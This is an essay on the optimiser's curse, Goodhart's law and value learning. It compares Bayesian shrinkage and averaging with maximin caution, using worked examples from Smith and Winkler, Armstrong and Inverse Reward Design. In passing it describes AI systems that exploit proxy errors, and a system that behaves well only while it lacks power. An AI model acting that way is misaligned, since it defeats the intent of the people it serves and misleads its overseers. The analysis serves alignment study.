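# Bayesian averaging and conservative decision rules as answers to the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law in value learning

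## How choosing the best-looking option goes wrong

In value learning, an AI system tries to infer what people want from evidence and then acts on what it infers. The evidence may be people's choices, their feedback, or a reward function written by a programmer. It is never conclusive, so the system's estimates are imperfect. A system that always picks the option with the highest estimated value will therefore tend to pick options whose value it has overestimated. AI safety researchers disagree about the remedy. Some want the system to represent its uncertainty properly and do whatever is best on average, while others do not trust that average and want a more cautious rule.

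Both camps use the terms *true utility* and *proxy*. The true utility is a function that gives each outcome a number for how good it really is by the standards of the people the system serves. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, doubts that any single function captures human preferences. Even if one does, nobody can write it down, so the system optimises a proxy, a measure or learned function that stands in for it. For a system that answers questions, the proxy might be a *reward model*, a function trained on human ratings that scores answers in place of a human judge.

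Suppose such a system has two hypotheses about its users, that they want accurate answers or that they want long ones. Before it sees any ratings, it gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. These starting probabilities are its *prior*. Then a user prefers a long, sloppy answer to a short, accurate one. Say that users who want length would make this choice 80% of the time, and users who want accuracy 20%. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, which gives 0.40 for length and 0.10 for accuracy. It then rescales these to add up to one, giving 0.8 and 0.2. These updated probabilities are the system's *posterior*.

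*Expected-utility maximisation* is the standard rule for acting on such probabilities. For each action, multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability, add up the products, and take the action with the largest sum. The same recipe works when the uncertainty concerns the utility function itself. If the candidates are $U_1, \dots, U_k$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the value of action $a$ is

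$$p_1U_1(a) + p_2U_2(a) + \dots + p_kU_k(a).$$

This is *Bayesian averaging*. It yields one number per action, and that number is still an estimate.

### The optimiser's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described what happens to estimates when someone uses them to choose between options. The paper opens with an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment. Their analysis seems fair and she can find no fault in it, but she is still sceptical, and Smith and Winkler argue that she is right to be.

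Their set-up has $n$ options with true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$, where an option's true value is the expected value that an analyst with unlimited time, money and computing power would arrive at. A real study, costing perhaps 50,000 dollars where the full analysis might cost millions, produces estimates $V_1, \dots, V_n$. Assume that these are unbiased, so that for any given option the errors average out to zero. The decision maker takes the option with the highest estimate, $i^*$. The optimiser's curse is that the true value of $i^*$ is, on average, lower than its estimate, even though every estimate is unbiased.

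The simplest example comes from the original paper. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) repeats it. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. An estimate picked in advance is zero on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. A decision maker who chooses the option with the highest estimate therefore expects to gain 0.85 on average, but gains nothing.

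The average disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a diminishing rate. If the options are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, it is 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook passage that gives about two for thirty options. With a million options, the average is just under five.

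The general proof takes two lines. Let $b$ be the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than $b$, and the second holds because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The right-hand side averages to zero because the estimate of $b$ is unbiased, so the disappointment on the left-hand side averages to zero or more. This average is strictly positive whenever some other option has a chance of getting a higher estimate than $b$.

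This is consistent with the estimates being unbiased. An unbiased estimate is correct on average for an option fixed beforehand, but which option wins depends on the errors. Overestimated options are more likely to win, so winners are overestimated more often than options in general.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate creates an upward bias only when errors differ between options. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the winner then looks better than it is. If the errors are always the same, that chance drops to 50% and the bias disappears. An analyst who overrates every plan for an oil field because she overestimates the amount of oil in the ground has a different bias, which doesn't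 change her ranking of the plans.

### Disappointment and error

Disappointment alone does no harm. In the three-option example, the decision maker expected 0.85 and got zero, but the other two options would also have given her zero. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, argues that in decision trees the forecast is over-optimistic but the decisions behind it may still be good. A harmful error means choosing one option when a better one was available.

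In Smith and Winkler's second example, the two diverge. The three options now have true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, and the noise is as before. The original figures for disappointment came from a faulty simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. At a separation of 1.0, the correction raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54. Some of the corrected values follow.

| Separation Δ | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
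|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Disappointment is greatest in the top row, where a mistake is impossible because the options are equally good. To see how much of the disappointment in the other rows is real loss, split it into three parts:

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} = (V_{i^*} - V_b) + (V_b - \mu_b) + (\mu_b - \mu_{i^*}).$$

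The middle part averages to zero. The last part is the value the decision maker gives up by not choosing the best option. Since the first part is never negative, the average loss cannot exceed the average disappointment. At a separation of 1.0 she chooses wrongly 27% of the time and each mistake reduces the value she gets by at least 1, so her average loss lies between 0.27 and 0.54. At a separation of 2.0 it lies between 0.16 and 0.21, so most of the disappointment is real loss.

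The losses can be far larger when some estimates are much noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the agent estimates them with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the standard deviation is 100. The highest estimate among the five bad actions will be about 96 on average (−20 plus 1.16 standard deviations, the average for the highest of five estimates). An agent that chooses the action with the highest raw estimate picks a bad one roughly nine times in ten.

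An agent can ignore the curse when choosing, and correct for it only when forecasting, if the noise is similar across options and nothing else distinguishes them. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, says that an agent facing only the curse should still take the option with the highest score, since it remains the best bet even if the score is too high. That advice is badly wrong in the ten-action case, where the agent would need to shrink the noisier estimates further towards a prior before comparing them.

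An inflated forecast can also do harm when another choice depends on it. In Gelman's trees, someone picks the best-looking option at each branch and then adds up the winning estimates to value the whole tree, so the total is too high. A machine that compares its best plan with doing nothing has a similar problem, because only the plan's estimate was selected for being high.

### Goodhart's law

The optimiser's curse concerns errors that are random noise around the right answer. Proxies also fail in other ways, and the usual name for all of these failures is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone starts to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and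 Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the type closest to the optimiser's curse, which Garrabrant counts as an instance of it. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses height in basketball as an example. Height helps, but a random seven-footer in his twenties is probably a worse player than the best player in the world, whom the summary puts at 6'3". Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal at the top end.

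The damage from choosing the best-looking option depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same simple model, in which the proxy equals the goal plus a discrepancy. When the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, they find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. When it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own distribution, enormous errors are rare but more common than enormous successes. Then, among the top-scoring options, a higher score goes with a *lower* true value, so optimising the proxy harder beyond that point makes the outcome worse.

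*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation leads outside the range where people have observed the proxy and the goal to go together. Robert Wadlow, whose pituitary disorder made him the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example, in which the proxy and the goal are positively correlated normal variables and only points inside a large circle around the origin are possible. Someone who draws a moderate number of points and keeps the one with the highest proxy will do well on the goal too. With ever more draws, the chosen point approaches the point on the circle where the proxy is highest, and there the goal is back at zero because the boundary, rather than the correlation, determines the outcome.

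In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an example from language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and a system that optimises against it will produce longer answers that are no more informative.

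In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals responds to the proxy. In the standard story, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the cobra population ended up larger than before. In AI, the other party might be the system being trained. Garrabrant's example is a system that behaves as people want only while it lacks the power to do otherwise, so its good record in training doesn't reliably predict what it will do later.

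A statistician who knows how large the noise is can, in principle, correct for regressional Goodhart. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) thought it the easiest of the four kinds to beat ("just use Bayes!"), though Demski withdrew that claim in the essay mentioned above. Extremal Goodhart is harder because it requires extrapolation, and data from ordinary cases may contain no sign of what changes in extreme ones.

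### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law in value learning. According to Arbital, a powerful agent that optimises a proxy will in effect seek out the places where the proxy exceeds the true utility. An option can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and a search for high scores finds both kinds. This can happen even if the agent has no ill will and doesn't know that the proxy is wrong. It can also happen when the agent improves a plan in small steps instead of comparing options one by one, because steps that make the proxy overrate the plan more also raise its score.

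The curse should get worse as systems get more capable, since a stronger search covers more options and finds smaller loopholes. It should also draw the system towards options where value learning worked badly, because the largest errors are there. The proxy may also omit a whole variable. Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Armstrong's own example is an AI whose target mentions only world GDP and human survival. No function of those two quantities will give it the goal of making people happy.

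The executive eventually finds out that the investment earned less than her analysts promised. A machine with a mistaken proxy, however, may get exactly the score it predicted, which leaves it no prediction error to learn from.

It remains unclear how general the curse is. According to Arbital, nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions. Arbital describes one case where the curse does little harm. If the proxy and the true utility follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, taking the highest proxy is still the best strategy and will probably give a very good result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's thick-tailed errors are part of the missing condition. Arbital also notes that an AI that maximised happiness would produce more smiles than there would otherwise have been, but an AI that maximised smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces, which contain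 no happiness. So a proxy can be a reasonable guide near good outcomes and still be highest at a worthless one.

One response is to have the system consider several candidate proxies instead of treating one as the truth. The two-hypothesis system above does this, assigning probability 0.8 to users wanting length and 0.2 to their wanting accuracy. Suppose it can give a long, padded answer, worth 10 if users want length and −20 if they want accuracy, or a short, accurate one, worth 2 if they want length and 7 if they want accuracy. The averages are 4 and 3, so Bayesian averaging favours the padded answer. Maximin, which compares worst cases, favours the short one. If the probability of the accuracy hypothesis were 0.25, averaging would also favour the short answer, by 3.25 to 2.5. The outcome therefore depends on how far the system can rely on its own probabilities, and on whether its candidates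 include anything close to the truth.

Armstrong and Demski disagree about whether a machine that is unsure of the true utility function should average over its candidates or act more cautiously than that. Armstrong defends averaging. He argues that any good reason for caution can go into the calculation, where the system can weigh it against other things of value. Demski replies that a weighted mixture of not-quite-right functions is also not quite right, and asks why it should withstand heavy optimisation any better than the functions it combines.

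## The case for averaging over possible values

The Bayesian remedy for the optimiser's curse is to choose the option with the highest expected true value given the estimates, rather than the option with the highest estimate. An estimate is evidence about an option's true value, and how much it should count depends on how noisy it is and on which values were plausible beforehand. Smith and Winkler recommended this remedy in the paper where they named the curse.

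The calculation is short when everything follows a normal distribution. Suppose the true values have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$ across options, and each estimate $V_i$ is the true value plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The expected true value of option $i$, given its estimate, is then

$$\hat\mu_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}\,(V_i - m).$$

The fraction lies between zero and one, so the formula pulls every estimate towards the prior mean and pulls the noisiest ones hardest. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*.

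Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with a noise standard deviation of 2, and option B has an estimate of 2 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. A's estimate is multiplied by 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, which gives a corrected value of 0.6, and B's is multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, which gives 1.6. B is therefore the better choice, despite its lower estimate. The probability that B is truly better is about 84%, and A's estimate would have to be 8 for the two corrected values to be equal.

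The same formula helps the agent in Arbital's ten-action example, where the estimates of the five bad actions had a standard deviation of 100. If the agent has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 20, the highest estimate among the bad actions typically shrinks from about 96 to about 4, while the highest among the good ones stays at about 12. The agent then picks a bad action less than once in a hundred times, instead of nine times in ten.

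### Why the disappointment disappears

Let $k$ be the option with the highest corrected value. Its average disappointment, over all the true values and estimates that might occur, is zero:

$$E[\mu_k - \hat\mu_k] = E_V\big[E[\mu_k \mid V] - \hat\mu_k\big] = E_V[\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_k] = 0.$$

The first step averages over the true values with the estimates held fixed, then averages over the estimates. Fixing the estimates also fixes the choice of $k$, and the expected true value of that option is, by definition, its corrected value. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, gives this identity for an agent that observes a proxy utility function and must choose an action. The team concluded that Bayes beats Goodhart in this sense.

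The raw estimates were also unbiased, but only the corrected ones remain unbiased after selection. Smith and Winkler explain why in a passage that a reader quotes under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. A raw estimate is right on average for given true values, whereas a corrected value is right on average for given estimates. When the agent chooses, it knows the estimates but not the true values, so only the second guarantee applies.

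Correcting the estimates also leads to better choices. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, gives a short proof. If $j$ is the option with the highest raw estimate, then

$$E[\mu_k] - E[\mu_j] = E_V[\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_j] \ge 0,$$

because no option has a higher corrected value than $k$. The proof never uses the fact that $j$ has the highest raw estimate. Let $j$ be the choice of any other rule that works from the same information, such as maximin or a random pick from the better options, and the inequality still holds. This is the strongest argument on the Bayesian side. If the agent's probabilities are right, no conservative rule can achieve a higher average true utility than averaging does, and the best it can hope for is a tie.

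For example, three options have true values that vary with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise in their estimates also has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 1.20, but that option's true value averages only 0.60. The fraction in the formula is one half, so the corrected value also averages 0.60. Because the estimates are equally noisy, the correction changes the forecast but not which option is chosen.

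*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also explains an apparent paradox. With a very wide prior the fraction approaches one, so the Bayesian agent does almost exactly what the naive one does, yet only the Bayesian agent is supposed to escape the curse. The identity holds only if the true values vary as widely as the prior implies. In that case, the differences between options are usually so large compared with the noise that the highest estimate nearly always belongs to the best option, and there is little disappointment to correct. An agent with a wide prior that faces nearly equal options is not protected from the curse in this way.

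### Where the prior comes from

An agent can learn part of its prior from the estimates themselves. In *hierarchical* Bayesian analysis, the mean and spread of the true values are also unknown and have their own prior. Smith and Winkler used this method, as did Gelman and two colleagues in an independent 2007 paper, as Gelman recounts in *The optimizer's curse*.

In a good test case from a comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, ten boxes hold gold coins, and each label shows the number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. The dice for the first box have only one side, so its label of 50 is exact. The dice for the other nine have 20 sides, and the labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine of these boxes hold 45 coins, so an agent that picks the box marked 60 gets five fewer than the first box holds. The nine labels have a variance of about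 72, and the dice alone would produce about 67, which suggests that the boxes' contents hardly differ. Nine labels give only a rough estimate of the spread, but an agent that relied on it would shrink its estimate for the box marked 60 to about 49 and take the certain 50.

Hierarchical methods do not need a perfect model to be useful. Companies that test many versions of a product and adopt the winner also face the optimiser's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its form of shrinkage reduces this bias even when the data substantially violate the model's assumptions. This result is encouraging about moderate errors in a prior, but it is weaker evidence about an AI considering an unprecedented action, because product tests are numerous and resemble one another.

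An agent can also avoid disappointment without a prior by making two independent estimates of each option. It chooses with the first and forecasts with the second, which is unbiased for the winner because it wasn't used to make the choice. Double Q-learning, introduced by Hado van Hasselt, applies this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The standard Q-learning algorithm updates the value of an action using the highest estimated value among the next actions, so it tends to overestimate. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, selects the next action with one and takes its value from the other. However, splitting the evidence means that the agent chooses using only part of it. Unlike shrinkage, splitting also does nothing to stop a very noisy option from winning.

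### When a very high score is bad news

The formula above assumes that the agent knows how noisy each estimate is. When it doesn't, a very high score is evidence both that the option is good and that the estimate is unreliable. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in nine estimates out of ten and 5 in the tenth, and the agent cannot tell which is which. With the same prior as before (mean 0, variance 1), Bayes' rule gives the following.

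| Estimate | Probability that it is a reliable one | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| 2.5 | 0.79 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

Reliable estimates almost never reach 4, so an estimate of 4 is probably one of the noisy ones. An option with an estimate of 4 is therefore worth less on average than one with an estimate of 1. Above 5, the expected value rises again, but only by about 1/26 for each additional unit in the estimate.

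Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, modelled human success and found that the most successful agents can be less skilled on average than those just below them. Every agent has a fixed level of skill. In one model each success makes the next more likely, as when a hit record brings a musician more attention, and in the other the results contain random noise. The pattern appears if either effect is strong enough. The blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains why. Extremely skilled agents are rare, and luck can hardly improve their results, so moderately skilled agents who had a lucky run outnumber them at the top. In one simulation, with 50 rounds and five million players, the top finishers were about five percentage points less skilled than players further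 down, according to The Independent's *Coming second place means you win in the end, according to scientist*. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, in *When More Selection is Worse*, show that even when performance is just skill plus noise, repeated selection may first raise and later lower the average skill of the survivors.

Some real data have the same shape. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single, and acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for theirs. In Swedish records for tens of thousands of men, average scores on a military cognitive test rose with later earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year, then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. Neither pattern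 proves that the model's mechanism is the cause. Family connections might explain part of the Swedish plateau, and a cognitive test measures only some of what makes people good at their jobs.

The AI Safety Camp team ran the equivalent simulations for proxies. They drew the actions' true values from either a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5 or a standard normal distribution, then added normal errors. The standard deviation of each action's error was itself drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. In both cases, the expected true value was much higher for actions with middling proxy scores than for those with the highest scores, where it fell back towards the prior mean. In another simulation, the errors clustered around −1, 0 and 1, and the expected true value rose and fell several times as the proxy score increased, because a score just under 0.5 probably belongs to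 a good action with almost no error, while a score just above 0.5 probably belongs to a bad action with an error near +1.

An agent that maximises the proxy does badly in these simulations. An agent with the correct prior and error distribution would choose an action with a middling proxy score over the top-scoring ones. It would look cautious, although it is maximising expected true utility and has no rule against extreme scores.

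### Knowing that the proxy is wrong

In value learning, the agent must also consider that the proxy as a whole may differ from the true utility, and it needs some idea of how. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong (2019) starts with an agent that knows almost nothing about this difference. He writes the true utility as $U = V + W$, where $V$ is now the proxy function and $W$ is the unknown error. If the agent considers every possible error $W$ exactly as likely as its opposite $-W$, the errors cancel out and the expected value of $U$ is $V$. The agent then maximises the proxy, so uncertainty alone does not change its behaviour.

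Armstrong then adds the single fact that maximising this proxy would do harm. Let $\pi_0$ be some default policy and $\pi_V$ the policy that maximises $V$. The new fact is that the default has the higher expected true utility, $E[U \mid \pi_0] > E[U \mid \pi_V]$. Replacing $U$ with $V + W$ and rearranging gives

$$E[W \mid \pi_0] - E[W \mid \pi_V] \;>\; E[V \mid \pi_V] - E[V \mid \pi_0] \;\ge\; 0.$$

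If some error $W$ satisfies this restriction, then $-W$ does not, so the errors no longer cancel. The agent then maximises $V$ plus the average of the errors that remain possible, so its policy generally differs from $\pi_V$. The restriction is tightest for powerful agents, because they can push the proxy furthest above its default level.

His example is a factory whose true goal is to make nails and whose proxy counts straight pieces of metal. The error is the number of nails minus the number of pieces. Reversing its sign would give a true goal of twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which makes no sense as a human goal. Anyone who fears Goodhart's law in such a factory already knows that the error is in one direction, and the agent can use this knowledge too.

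Readers of the post doubted that one inequality could achieve much, because the agent may find another policy with a very high proxy score that exploits a different error, and the inequality gives little information about that policy. Someone conceded in reply that a single bit of information can't help much. Another reader described an agent with the proxy $x$ when the true utility is $x + 2y$. It starts with $x = 2$ and $y = 10$, for a true utility of 22, and raises $x$ to 10, which brings the true utility to 30. But $x$ and $y$ draw on a common pool of 20 units, so from then on each extra unit of $x$ takes away a unit of $y$, and at $x = 20$ the true utility is down to 20. Even an agent that knew a term was missing and a limit existed could not tell from this where to stop. A Bayesian can reply that the agent only needs sensible probabilities for the weight of $y$ and the size of the pool,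 not their exact values, and should stop when the expected gain from another unit of $x$ turns negative. The difficulty is then in choosing those probabilities.

In an earlier post, *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (April 2019), Armstrong gave the agent more information. A robot must cross a room to reach a flag, loses points for every turn it takes, and runs over a baby on the way. The programmers add a penalty for running over babies, after which the robot steers around the baby and smashes some vases. Armstrong proposes that the robot should treat the baby as an example that the programmers picked from a longer list of valuable things they could not write out in full. From other labelled examples, it might learn that people value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby. An unfamiliar object then carries an expected penalty one sixtieth as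 large as the baby's, and the robot will go around it whenever the detour loses fewer points than that.

The robot could also correct for its programmers' overconfidence. Suppose they first say that one object in twelve matters, then revise this to one in nine and one in six as more objects get broken. In hindsight, they value one in three. A robot that notices they underestimate every time can go directly from one in six to one in three, which doubles the expected penalty for breaking an unfamiliar object. Armstrong believed that an agent that accounted for all such uncertainty would have no Goodhart problem. He admitted in the comments that the part of his proposal about uncertainties nobody has thought of yet was more an aspiration than a method.

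### The robot that goes left for ever

Averaging can produce behaviour that looks like a textbook Goodhart failure even after an agent has absorbed everything its designers know. Another of Armstrong's robots is on a row of three squares and can move one square or stay put each turn. Its true goal gives it a point either for each turn in the left square or for each turn in the right square. The robot assigns these two possibilities probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and cannot learn more. A turn on the left is therefore worth 0.501 points in expectation and a turn on the right 0.499. The robot goes left and stays there for ever, ignoring a goal that is only 0.2 percentage points less likely to be the true one.

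Armstrong argues that maximising the likelier goal is nevertheless the best policy by the standards of both goals. Two people, one favouring each goal, could be asked to agree on a policy before they know which goal will turn out likelier. If each goal is equally likely to come out ahead, a robot that maximises the likelier one gives each person an even chance of getting all the turns, so over 1,000 turns each expects about 500 points. A robot that kept walking from one end to the other would spend half its time in the middle and give each of them only 250. Both should therefore prefer the first policy, even though one of them will regret it once they know which goal is likelier.

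The comparison makes the policy look slightly better than it is. A robot that spent half its time on the left, crossed once and spent the rest on the right would give each person almost 500 points for certain. They should be nearly indifferent between that and a 50% chance of getting all the points, but only because the example assumes that half as many points are exactly half as good.

Armstrong thinks that people expect disaster from such behaviour because they know things about real goals that the example leaves out, including that some outcomes serve several goals at once. If the example also had a square worth 0.7 under the left goal and 0.5 under the right, and another with these figures reversed, the first would have an expected value of 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.60. This beats 0.501 for the left square, so a robot that averages would choose the compromise. A robot that adopts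 only its most likely goal would still go left for ever. The two methods agreed in the original example only because no square served both goals and neither goal was easier to satisfy.

### How averaging produces hedging

Diminishing returns change the robot's behaviour more. Suppose that after $n$ turns in a square, the next turn there is worth $1/(1 + \ln n)$. This value drops fast at first and then very slowly, so over long periods the total is almost proportional to time. Armstrong finds that a robot that slightly discounts the future will still keep returning to both squares forever, as long as neither has zero probability. With odds of 50.1 to 49.9 in favour of the left, and ignoring the turns lost in crossing, a robot that has spent 1,000 turns on the right will have spent about 1,030 on the left. With odds of 90 to 10, it first visits the right after about 3,000 turns.

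The hedging is easier to see when the agent divides a fixed budget. Let it give a share $s$ to one goal, which has probability $p$, and the rest to the other, and let the value of each goal be the logarithm of its share. The agent maximises

$$p \ln s + (1 - p)\ln(1 - s),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $s = p$. It splits the budget in proportion to its probabilities, 50.1% to 49.9% in the robot's case. Nobody has told it to be fair or careful. It hedges because the first units given to a neglected goal are worth more than the last units given to a favoured one.

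Armstrong believes that human values are not linear. He argues that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both, so a utility function that trades friendship for fun at a constant rate leaves out something people already know. On this view, people fear Goodhart's law partly because they imagine agents with linear goals, while their own goals are not linear.

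The agent must know which goals have diminishing returns, and a small mistake about this can do great harm. For example, an agent might divide a million units between two goals. The first has probability 99% and a value equal to the logarithm of what it receives, and the second has probability 1% and a value equal to the amount it receives. If the first goal gets $x$ units, the agent maximises $0.99 \ln x + 0.01\,(1{,}000{,}000 - x)$. The best $x$ is 99, so the goal that is almost certainly right gets only 99 units and the other gets 999,901.

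Some goals are easier to score highly on than others, and this is an extreme case. An agent with many candidate goals will concentrate on the few that are easy to satisfy and not too improbable, which Armstrong compares to the winner's curse in auctions. For instance, giving people flourishing lives is complicated, but increasing a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives" may be easy. He recommends rescaling the goals before averaging them, perhaps so that each runs from 0 to 1 over the outcomes the agent can bring about. In the budget example, this reverses the result, and the more likely goal gets the whole budget.

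Armstrong concedes that all the standard ways of rescaling introduce distortions, though he considers them small. They deserve some attention because doubling the scale of a goal affects the agent's decisions exactly as doubling its odds would, so choosing the scales is in effect choosing part of the prior.

### Conflicting goals and improbable ones

Averaging is riskier when satisfying one goal damages another. Suppose the robot's two compromise squares are replaced by one worth 1.5 to the left goal and −0.1 to the right, and another with those values reversed. The robot now chooses the first, which has an expected value of 0.70, and so damages the right-hand goal because of the same 0.2-percentage-point difference in probability. The two people would still have agreed to this in advance, since an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 is worth 0.7 to each. But a slight error in the probabilities can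 now send the robot to the square that damages the true goal.

Armstrong describes the general case with the *Pareto boundary*, the set of outcomes where serving one goal better means serving another worse. If the boundary bulges outwards, compromises serve every goal fairly well, and a small error in the probabilities has a small effect. If it is flat, compromises are no better than mixtures of the extremes, and a small error can move the outcome from one end to the other. He expects a flat boundary more often when goals directly oppose each other than when they compete for resources. One of his examples of opposed goals is keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, the view that what matters is reducing suffering.

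The agreement between the two people also depended on each goal having the same chance of being judged the likelier one. That may not hold in real value learning, because many learning methods favour simple hypotheses and what people want is probably complicated. If a prior halves a goal's probability for every extra bit in its description, a goal 20 bits longer than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight, and the evidence must favour it by about a million to one to make the two equally likely. Someone who knew beforehand that their goal was the complicated one would have no reason to agree to a policy of serving the likelier goal.

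Armstrong considers this the hardest of his conditions to secure. He thinks its extreme form, in which the true goal has zero probability, is probably the most important problem in the area. He would prefer to make the true goal more probable. If that isn't possible, he would force the AI to be fairer between the candidate goals than their probabilities warrant, which means giving up pure averaging.

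## The case for planning against the worst plausible hypothesis

The proof that no rule beats averaging assumes that the agent's probabilities are right. A defender of caution can accept the proof but reject this assumption, because on some questions an agent has almost no evidence and its probabilities mostly reflect how somebody happened to set up the prior.

Maximin requires less. Suppose the agent keeps a set $S$ of hypotheses that it finds plausible, and values each plan by its worst expected result among them. Let $V_\nu(\pi)$ be the value of plan $\pi$ if hypothesis $\nu$ is true. If the true hypothesis is in $S$, then for every plan

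$$V_{\text{true}}(\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{\nu \in S} V_\nu(\pi).$$

The inequality holds for every plan, so it holds for whichever plan the agent picks, even after a search through a million of them. Selection therefore cannot turn the lower bound into an overestimate, as it does with unbiased estimates. The bound may be far too low, and the plan with the best worst case may be mediocre, but the optimiser's curse is gone in the sense that the forecast is not too high on average. This guarantee requires only that the true hypothesis is in the set, whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.06.

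### Lava the designer never considered

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of caution to reward functions that people write by hand. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so the value her reward function gives to lava is arbitrary, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava. The paper's robot instead treats the function as evidence about what Alice wants, and interprets it in light of the environment she wrote it for.

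In the model, the reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, $w \cdot \phi$, where the features might be the numbers of dirt, grass and lava squares. Let $w^*$ be Alice's true weights and $\tilde w$ the ones she wrote down. She is likelier to write a function if it produces behaviour that is good by her true standards in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp(\lambda\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi).$$

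Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in training, and $\lambda$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the true weights.

The posterior is informative about grass, because someone who liked grass would hardly have written a function that keeps the robot off it. It is uninformative about lava because the training environment has none. The robot crosses no lava there whatever the reward function, so the lava weight drops out of the calculation. If the prior treats the weights as independent, seeing Alice's function doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

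Suppose an agent assigns equal probability to a patch of lava being worth +10 or −10, and crossing it saves 4 points of travel. Compared with going round, the short cut is worth either 14 or −6. The average is 4, so a planner that averages drives across. A maximin planner compares the worst case, −6, with 0 for going round, and goes round. By its own probabilities, it gives up 4 points on average to avoid a possible loss of 6.

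The averaging planner would behave the same way if it were certain that lava was worth nothing. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, maximising expected reward under a distribution over weights is the same as planning with the average weights, since $E[w \cdot \phi] = E[w] \cdot \phi$. The robot's uncertainty about lava therefore has no effect on its route. A Bayesian can reply that the robot should have had a better prior, under which strange terrain is usually harmful. In this example, averaging would avoid the lava only if the probability that lava is worth −10 were above 0.7.

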